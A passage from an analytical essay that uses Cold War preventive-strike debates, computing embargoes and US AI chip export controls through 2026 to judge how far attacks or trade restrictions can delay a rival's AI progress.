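Ownership also affects the response to an attack. Saddam could put 7,000 scientists to work on a bomb without needing it to make a profit. A company has to persuade investors and insurers, and it might abandon an exposed site instead of rebuilding there. But unlike a bomb programme, an AI company earns money from the machines that train its models, so its customers help pay for rebuilding. A government that considers AI vital could also provide money, air defences and secrecy, and Iraq's response to the Osirak raid suggests that it might do so quickly.

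If the owner stayed commercial, outsiders could follow the reconstruction more easily than they could follow Iraq's secret programme, because a company has to connect customers, needs large amounts of power and usually wants investors to know what it is building. The trained models would be much harder to track, because they can be copied. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium could not be copied and had to be stored in some physical place.

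Attackers of nuclear reactors also faced a deadline, since they wanted to strike before the fuel became dangerous. Attacking a data centre does not spread radiation, so an attacker could wait until the last months of a race, when a delay seems most valuable. Waiting would give the attacker more time to gather information but leave less time to try milder measures first.

None of the states that suffered these delays could retaliate with nuclear weapons, because the attackers wanted to act before their targets had any. The United States and China could, and the harm could far exceed the entire benefit in dispute, so even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would outweigh a two-year delay.

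The nearest thing to an exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles towards Dimona, the centre of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons programme. Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition, the missiles landed far from the reactor, and Israel did not strike back.

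## Cases in which great powers considered a preventive strike and held back

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking another major power to stop or limit its nuclear weapons. American officials discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union until the mid-1950s, and in 1963 they planned attacks on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union threatened the same sites in 1969. Each target could have badly hurt the attacker or its allies, and neither government attacked.

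### The Soviet bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, and its officials knew this would not last. The military historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread among them after 1945. They were often cryptic when arguing for it, because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was more open. He wanted an international authority to control atomic energy and argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. He expected Soviet leaders to give in, but accepted that the threat was useless unless the West was ready to carry it out. In a 1948 talk at a London school, he said the choices were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview.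 Like the supporters of MAIM, he hoped a threat of attack would lead to international control.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A month earlier, the CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Anyone who wanted to strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb therefore missed the chance while believing there were years left.

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) showed that interest in preventive war against the Soviet Union reached well into the American government and lasted until about 1954. Supporters wanted to fight before the United States lost its lead, while the Soviet Union had few bombs and little ability to deliver them to American cities. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended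 General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

A committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a major review of American strategy in April 1950, likewise judged that Moscow would not surrender after an attack and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant.

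Eisenhower considered preventive war more seriously than Truman had. He wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the option of deliberately provoking war before the Soviet Union had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would betray American principles. Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having, since it would leave a starving and ungoverned territory stretching from Germany to the Pacific. By the end of that year, his administration had officially rejected preventive war.

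### American plans against China

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to reconstruct the American debate about acting against China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were the main advocates of action. In January 1963 Bundy told the CIA director that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Kennedy expected China to be America's main opponent by the late 1960s and feared that a bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. One official recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the few Chinese facilities. Kennedy took this position before anyone in the government had completed a thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change.

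In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs reviewed ways of coercing China. The options included propaganda, blockades, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called it "unrealistic" to use overt military force to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, and he pointed out that China might sign under pressure and then break its word. The chiefs also warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone, but they thought it might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

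The administration therefore approached Moscow. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin would discuss only an American plan to give West Germany a share in a NATO nuclear force. Kennedy considered dropping that plan in return for help against China, and a Pentagon official drafted a paper that ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said the bomb would make China "more restrained". Word of such talks would also have damaged him in the communist world.

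Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had military action in mind, and Bundy later said there had been no "serious planning or real intent". The records contradict him about the planning. On 31 July 1963 a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons, and the Chiefs completed it in December. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested considering a nuclear attack instead.

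In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed another option, commando raids, and asked Washington for transport and technical help. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the Chinese nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down, and he did not want to repeat the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. The two governments still agreed to set up a group to study such raids.

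Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the strongest case for restraint. In a 1963 study he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American weapons could devastate China, which could not reach the United States with its own, so Chinese leaders would remain cautious. He did expect political trouble, because China's neighbours might move closer to Beijing, but he thought the United States could prevent this by reassuring them.

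In April 1964 Robert Johnson completed a second study, of possible methods of attack. He concluded that an American air raid would need too many flights, and that the CIA had no suitable agents in China. Taiwan could not mount an air raid without obvious American help. It could drop a team of 100 saboteurs, but they would damage a site without destroying it. Even a successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson also gave the arguments in favour of an attack, which were that it would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and possibly Japan's.

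Bundy felt that a summary of this thinking "defused the issue too much". But on 15 September 1964 he and the other senior advisers concluded that it would be better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation and without allies. President Lyndon Johnson agreed. They left open an attack during a wider war with China, or one made jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later Dobrynin again declined to discuss the matter. Johnson was also cautious because he was running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China.

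China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. In August, American analysts had predicted that it would not do so before the end of the year. They had assumed that China would use plutonium, from a reactor they wrongly believed was at Baotou, but the bomb contained enriched uranium. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had said might be impossible to complete, had been producing weapons-grade material since January. Even a fully successful raid on Baotou that year could therefore have left the main source of the bomb's uranium untouched.

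### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union was asking the United States about an attack on China. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, traces the crisis to 2 March, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in a border river. Mao apparently wanted to deter Soviet aggression with a single limited attack. Soviet leaders thought China was reckless to attack a much stronger power, and they used tanks and rocket artillery when fighting broke out again on 15 March.

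Moscow then combined offers of border talks with nuclear threats. Its radio stations told Chinese listeners how powerful Soviet missiles were, and in June its bombers practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had dismissed the early threats as "an empty show of strength". But in August the Soviet diplomat Boris Davydov asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Soviets also sounded out several foreign communist parties. On 27 August the director of the CIA told the press about these approaches.

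Gerson argues that Moscow's questions to other governments about an attack convinced Chinese leaders the threat was real, because Moscow was unlikely to ask about an attack it did not intend to make. China agreed to talks within weeks. Its leaders then began to fear, on little evidence, that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. In mid-October they fled Beijing and put their small nuclear force on full alert, the only time China has done so, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). The talks opened that month and ended the crisis, though a border settlement took more than a decade.

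Gerson counts this as a rare case in which nuclear threats forced an opponent to negotiate, but also finds that the threats made an accidental nuclear war much more likely. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects would face the same problem, because the rival has to believe the threat but may do something dangerous if it believes it too strongly.

The reasons for Soviet restraint are less clear than those for American restraint. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow ever intended to attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoirs that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted a massive nuclear strike, while other officers feared an endless war with a country too large to defeat. A defector's memoir is weak evidence, but China was trying to create the fear he describes. Gerson finds that China had little confidence in its few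 nuclear weapons and relied on its huge population and its readiness for a long conventional war.

American opposition may also have mattered. The official who lunched with Davydov told him that Washington would view a major conflict "with considerable concern" and would want to stay out of it. In another conversation, published by the National Security Archive, an American diplomat warned a Soviet colleague that a full-scale war might spread to other parts of the world.

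### When states consider an attack

The history of a single crisis cannot show how typical that crisis was, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compared pairs of states statistically to see which conditions made an attack on a nuclear programme, or serious consideration of one, more likely between 1941 and 2000. They counted an attack as seriously considered if leaders authorised one that did not happen, asked another government to help, or argued for one in private.

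The chance was higher when the two states had fought each other before, when the target was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests diverged. For past violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict clearly raised the chance, but by an uncertain amount. Other researchers later obtained the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether the result holds under different assumptions.

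The American interest in attacking China fits all three conditions. The two countries had fought in Korea and disagreed about most of Asia, and Mao's government was highly autocratic. Today they have the same history of war and a similar difference in political system. But the conditions mostly explain why governments consider an attack. They applied to China in both 1963 and 1964, so they cannot explain why Kennedy looked for a way to attack and President Johnson decided against it.

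The most surprising result in the working version of Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) is that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. They studied targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the result gives little guidance on an attack against a nuclear power. Fuhrmann later wrote that the expected military costs were part of the reason the United States did not bomb China, or North Korea in 1994. He also found that India called off a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation abroad.

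A separate comparison by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme in Washington, found that the risk of attack grows as a state gets closer to a nuclear weapon and then falls sharply once it has one. Rivals may hold back at that point because they fear nuclear retaliation, or because an attack can no longer stop the state from getting the weapon.

### Why they held back

Planners feared retaliation in every case, though often not with nuclear weapons. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, but American planners worried about Taiwan, their Asian bases and a wider war. In 1950 they worried about the Soviet army. A state may be able to deter an attack by threatening something the attacker values, even if it cannot reach the attacker's homeland.

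Doubts that an attack would have a lasting effect are also well documented. Robert Johnson expected an attack on China to delay its bomb by four or five years, which is longer than the delay that most real attacks have plausibly caused. He objected that even this delay would not justify an attack, because he thought a Chinese bomb would change little.

Because their intelligence was poor, planners hesitated to attack China for fear of missing an important site, and they also thought they had more time than they did. Better intelligence might have strengthened the case for attacking, since it would have identified Lanzhou as the right target and revealed how little time remained.

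Moral objection is the hardest reason for restraint to judge. Ridgway's objection seems to have been sincere, and Truman's government punished officers and rebuked officials who publicly advocated preventive war. But later officials privately considered using disguised aircraft, Taiwanese commandos and a joint operation with Moscow. They were looking for ways to attack without being blamed, which suggests that they worried more about how an attack would look than about whether it was wrong. Moral objection may still have mattered by limiting what a president could defend in public.

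The judgement that a Chinese bomb would be tolerable best explains why the United States held back in 1964. Kennedy and President Johnson faced almost the same risks and had similarly poor intelligence. Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as intolerable and kept looking for a partner. By 1964, Robert Johnson's view that it was tolerable had spread through the State Department, and one White House official thought this view greatly weakened the case for an attack. If the bomb was tolerable, even a moderate risk of war was reason enough to leave China alone. The comparison is imperfect because Kennedy died before the second study existed and might have reached the same decision.

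Events largely supported Robert Johnson's assessment. China did not use its bomb to dominate its neighbours, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China's ambush in 1969 fits Johnson's picture of a cautious China less well, but Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on the decision to carry it out. The Soviet bomb did not lead to nuclear war, but the two superpowers came close to one in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

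### Too few cases to rely on

Three crises without an attack are weak evidence about the next one. If a government had an even chance of attacking in each crisis, there would still be a one in eight chance (0.5³) that none of the three led to an attack. The same arithmetic applies to the safety of restraint, since a policy can carry a serious risk of disaster and still succeed three times.

The cases are also not a random sample. Governments that dismiss an attack at once leave few records, and some that came close may have kept theirs secret. The sites that governments left alone were often hard to find or destroy, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it found an easy target. No one can observe what would have happened if the United States had bombed China in 1964.

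Robert Johnson's argument also depended on the American arsenal remaining far superior after China's first test. China was still far from having missiles that could carry its bomb, so the United States could wait, watch and keep the option of attacking later. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear deterrent could not count on keeping that option, and would find it much harder to judge the danger tolerable.

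## Natural experiments: withholding computers and chips from a rival

Governments that decided not to attack a rival usually kept restricting what it could buy. Refusing a sale seldom leads to war, although the American oil embargo of 1941 helped push Japan to attack Pearl Harbor. Export control has become the most common way to disrupt a rival's computing. Embargoes are easier to learn from than raids because they last for years and affect whole industries.

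### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1950 the United States and its allies began to coordinate their restrictions on trade with communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It was an informal body in Paris with no founding treaty. Its members, which came to include most of NATO and Japan, agreed on lists of restricted goods and had to approve exceptions unanimously. They decided which computers to restrict mainly by speed. The lists also covered disk drives, chips and the equipment for making chips.

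CoCom never stopped the trade altogether. Western companies supplied mid-range machines for civilian work, sometimes on condition that they could check how the buyer used them. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell its Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service, because it could also have done military calculations.

Comparing the dates of similar machines gives a rough measure of the Soviet lag.

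| Capability | American machine | Soviet machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of compatible mainframes | IBM System/360, 1965 | ES series, about 1972 | About 7 years |
| 8-bit microprocessor | Intel 8080, 1974 | KR580, late 1970s | 3 to 5 years |
| Over 100 million operations a second | Cray-1, 1976 | Elbrus-2, about 1985 | About 9 years |

The table understates how far behind the Soviet Union was, because Soviet factories also made fewer machines, and those machines broke down more often. But the gap does not measure the delay the embargo caused, since the Soviet Union also lagged in cars and household appliances, which no embargo covered.

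Soviet factories had little reason to introduce new computers. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output quotas, and retooling put the quota at risk. Rival ministries built machines that could not run each other's programs. Around 1970 Moscow tried to solve that problem by basing a common line, the ES series, on IBM's System/360, which would also give it access to a large stock of existing software. Copying guaranteed a lag, because the work could not begin until IBM had a product on the market, and engineers then had to reproduce it with inferior parts. But copying cannot be the whole explanation, because Elbrus-2 was largely a Soviet design and its gap is the widest in the table.

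The embargo probably did the most harm to the supply of parts. An engineer can take a chip apart and trace its circuits, but manufacturing copies also requires knowing how to run a clean factory and having the machines that print and etch the silicon. Soviet agents and middlemen bought some of those machines illegally, but they could not as easily buy the spare parts, training and repairs that came with a legal sale.

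The embargo therefore explains more of the Soviet lag in using fast computers than of the lag in making them. If Control Data had been free to sell, the weather service could have had a Cyber 76 within a year or two, whatever the state of Soviet industry. After CoCom closed in 1994, Russian buyers quickly switched to Western computers, but Russia did not develop a chip industry that could compete abroad. This suggests that the embargo was not the only thing that had held Soviet manufacturers back, but it is weak evidence about the 1970s because Russia's economy had collapsed by then.

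France is a comparison case without central planning. In the mid-1960s Washington blocked the sale of a Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, to the French nuclear weapons programme. Partly in response, President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to build a national computer industry. The Americans soon relented, and France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The expensive plan continued, but the company it created never rivalled IBM and merged within ten years with a partly American-owned firm. France could buy most other Western technology throughout, so the plan's failure also shows how hard it was to catch IBM even without an embargo.

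### The Farewell affair

The embargo also encouraged theft. From 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to obtain Western technology. They included lists of the items sought and the names of officers who collected them. President Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source in July 1981.

Gus Weiss, a White House official, proposed using the shopping lists to supply the Soviet Union with products that would pass inspection but fail later. In *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article in a CIA journal, he wrote that doctored chips reached Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He gave no figures for the damage.

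The best-known story comes from Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary who had worked with Weiss. He claimed in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the CIA had planted sabotaged control software in a Siberian pipeline, causing a three-kiloton explosion in 1982 that was visible from space. Nobody has produced documents or satellite images to support this. A former KGB official from the region said that the only explosion he knew of that year was small and caused by bad construction. Other critics doubt that Soviet pipelines used such software at the time. Weiss had mentioned turbines but no explosion, a strange omission if he knew of one. The supply of flawed goods is plausible, given who described it, but the explosion should not count as evidence of what sabotage can achieve.

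A more certain result was the loss of the network. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and other Western governments expelled more. The Soviet Union also had to wonder which of its stolen designs were sound. An embargo can make sabotage easier because a buyer who cannot go to the manufacturer must trust a smuggler. Suspicion can also reduce legal sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

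### Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight

The American refusal in 2015 to supply chips for China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer is the clearest case of denial in computing, because the world's fastest supercomputers are ranked publicly. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, used Intel processors and ranked first from June 2013. Its owners planned to raise its peak speed to about 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) in 2015. Early that year the US Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which it believed were doing nuclear weapons work, and Intel could not get a licence to supply the upgrade.

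In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It ran the ranking's standard test at 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, on processors designed in China. TaihuLight was well under way before the ban. Chinese engineers had been developing its family of chips for about a decade and had built an earlier supercomputer with them by 2011. Many commentators nonetheless concluded that the ban had backfired, and it may have brought the project more money and attention.

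The ban on Intel parts delayed the Guangzhou centre by more than two years, but China as a whole by a year at most. The centre replaced some of its Intel parts with a Chinese accelerator and reached roughly the planned speed around the end of 2017. A second Chinese team already had its own parts, so the country had a machine of that class by mid-2016.

TaihuLight was a smaller achievement than its rank suggested. The standard test favours machines that do raw arithmetic quickly. On a second test, which depends more on how fast a machine can move data, TaihuLight managed about 0.37 petaflops against 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. Scientists also had to rewrite their programs for the unfamiliar processor. By relying on its own technology, China achieved a high score on the standard test sooner than it built a machine that was as useful for most work as that score implied.

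China's progress later became harder to measure. Washington restricted more Chinese supercomputer builders in 2019 and 2021, and China stopped entering its best machines in the ranking. Specialists believe that China had two machines ten times faster than TaihuLight by 2021, a year before an American machine officially reached that speed, but no public test confirms this.

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

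Since October 2022 the United States has applied this kind of refusal to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issues the rules and has said they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

The rules rely on total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The original rule also counted how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. A revision in October 2023 restricted those chips too, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has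 fast memory and is good at running trained models.

Controls on manufacturing apply earlier in the supply chain. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and China has never been able to buy one. In December 2024 new American rules restricted more chipmaking equipment, along with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that the rules also extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad. Washington can now tell a foreign factory that uses American tools what it may ship to China, whereas under CoCom it had to persuade its allies. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) records that the same package added 140 organisations to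 a trade blacklist.

| Date | American step | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New thresholds that catch the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Checks by chip factories on their customers, and a worldwide licensing plan | Tighter |
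| April to July 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed | Tighter, then looser |
| May 2025 | Worldwide licensing plan abandoned | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 sales considered case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

BIS set out the checks on chip factories in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), after the discovery that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had produced processors that ended up in AI chips sold by Huawei, China's leading designer. A customer acting as a front had ordered the processors.

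### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a faster chip than the H20 though a generation older than Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips bound for China, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales, arguing that a ban protected Chinese competitors.

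Few chips reached China for months. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July 2026. By then China was also delaying them, because it wanted its companies to buy domestic processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to August. It adds that the American allowance for each company was reportedly up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

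Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, a figure that covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H200 and H20. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the count is too high. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips, the average price would be a more plausible $24,000.

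On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments, and it also removed Chinese data centre revenue from its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether sales would resume. Washington had allowed H200 sales for most of a year, but for much of that time China refused to import the chip, which left Chinese companies as short of chips as an American ban would have.

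### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also obtained banned chips without a licence. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times, describes Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company that American and Singaporean officials had questioned in June 2025 about diverting chips to China. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a block list by that summer, but over the next eight months Megaspeed received shipments containing Nvidia chips worth more than $800 million in total. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance. Megaspeed says it follows the rules.

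Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. He has since conceded under oath that some chips went to China, according to a congressman quoted in Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. These are the generation after Hopper, and China is not allowed to buy them. Such patterns could show what kind of chip a developer used, but not whether it smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

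Chinese companies could legally rent chips in Malaysia or Japan over the internet because the chips never entered China. Renting was probably much more important than smuggling. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the chip industry historian Chris Miller cites estimates that renting supplies a fifth of the AI computing power used by Chinese technology companies and could have reached a third in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, forecast that renting would supply nearly a third by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%.

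It was also unclear for a time whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could buy the chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that such subsidiaries needed one wherever they were based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether this gap in the rules had ever existed.

The rule of November 2026 was the main attempt to stop the renting. BIS (2026) presents it as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s or H200s.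 Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 chips. The two figures are consistent if the lower one refers to newer chips with a TPP of about 36,000 each. Advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless an American company will use them.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that operate as one. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the rule by renting small amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites. That would be enough to answer customers' questions, but it would be awkward for training a frontier model, because the chips have to work closely together. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule's effect on Chinese AI could not yet be measured at the end of 2026.

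Its effect on other companies was faster. Nvidia reportedly froze orders from data centres in four Southeast Asian countries until it knew how to get licences. The rule also tightened checks on chip factories. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) reports that the rule affected decade-old manufacturing methods, which threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that designers in Israel faced immediate disruption because they could not qualify for one of the exemptions.

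Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, attributed the timing of the rule to a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies spying. If Doshi is right, the timing had little to do with Chinese progress in AI, which would make the rule unusually well suited to a natural experiment. Governments normally tighten controls when a rival is catching up, so even an effective control can look like a failure.

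### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on whether they count chips by location or by user. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled public records of large AI computing clusters. About 75% of the capacity they found was in the United States and 15% in China. Their data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have reason to conceal what they have. Counting by location also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a fifth of their compute is abroad, a 15% share by location becomes nearly 19% by user.

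Estimates of Huawei's output of AI chips vary even more. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that it would be at most 200,000 that year, while the research company SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. Huawei had a stock of processors made by TSMC, which it could package without new production at SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. A total that includes them shows how many chips China could deploy that year, but overstates how many its own factories can keep making. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory may limit output more than the supply of processors does.

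Chip counts also don't reflect differences in quality. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations multiplied expected output by performance. He estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. These were forecasts based on Huawei's published plans and on guesses about SMIC's factories.

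Huawei's phones allow a before-and-after comparison. In 2020 its best phone used a processor that TSMC had made with a 5-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). American rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC. The phone it released in August 2023 had a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, so Huawei was using a less advanced process than it had three years earlier. But many people had expected the controls to prevent SMIC from mastering even that process. TSMC had introduced its own 7-nanometre process in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

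Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the dates on which American and Chinese models first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison does not show how much shorter the gap would have been without the controls, or how many customers each company had enough chips to serve.

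The arithmetic of growth helps to explain why large losses of compute can produce short delays. If a country's compute multiplies by g every year and a control removes a share s of it, the country reaches any given amount later by

ln[1/(1 − s)] / ln g years.

| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute doubles yearly | Delay if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 months | 2 months |
| One third | 7 months | 4 months |
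| 40% | 9 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 15 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 25 months |

Rented compute is forecast to make up a third of China's total in 2027. If the November rule removed all of it, the delay would be four to seven months. Ending smuggling as well would raise the delay to six to nine months. If a rival's compute doubles every year, a control has to remove three quarters of it to delay the rival by two years.

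A control that slows the growth itself causes a delay that keeps getting longer. Suppose a ban on chipmaking tools means that compute doubles each year instead of tripling. Growing ninefold then takes 3.2 years instead of two, a delay of 14 months, and growing 81-fold takes 6.3 years instead of four. This is the best argument for concentrating on tools and memory, although the target also has more time to develop its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

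### Do the controls work or backfire?

Miller argues that the export controls work. American companies spent four years buying chips that their Chinese competitors could not legally import, and he considers this an important reason for their lead. The behaviour of Chinese companies supports him, since they would hardly pay for data centres in Malaysia or risk buying from smugglers if domestic chips were as good. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. Tencent's president said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China."

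Opponents reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before 2022 a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy an unproven Huawei chip when it could buy an Nvidia chip that came with software its engineers already knew. Now it must help Huawei to improve. James reports that domestic chips already dominated the market by the time the H200 arrived. The shortage also gave Chinese developers more reason to use chips efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, far fewer chips than American laboratories were using for comparable models.

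Investors seem to have believed both arguments. The day after the United States published the November rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. One day's trading is poor evidence about the next ten years, but it suggests the two sides are partly describing effects on different industries and over different periods.

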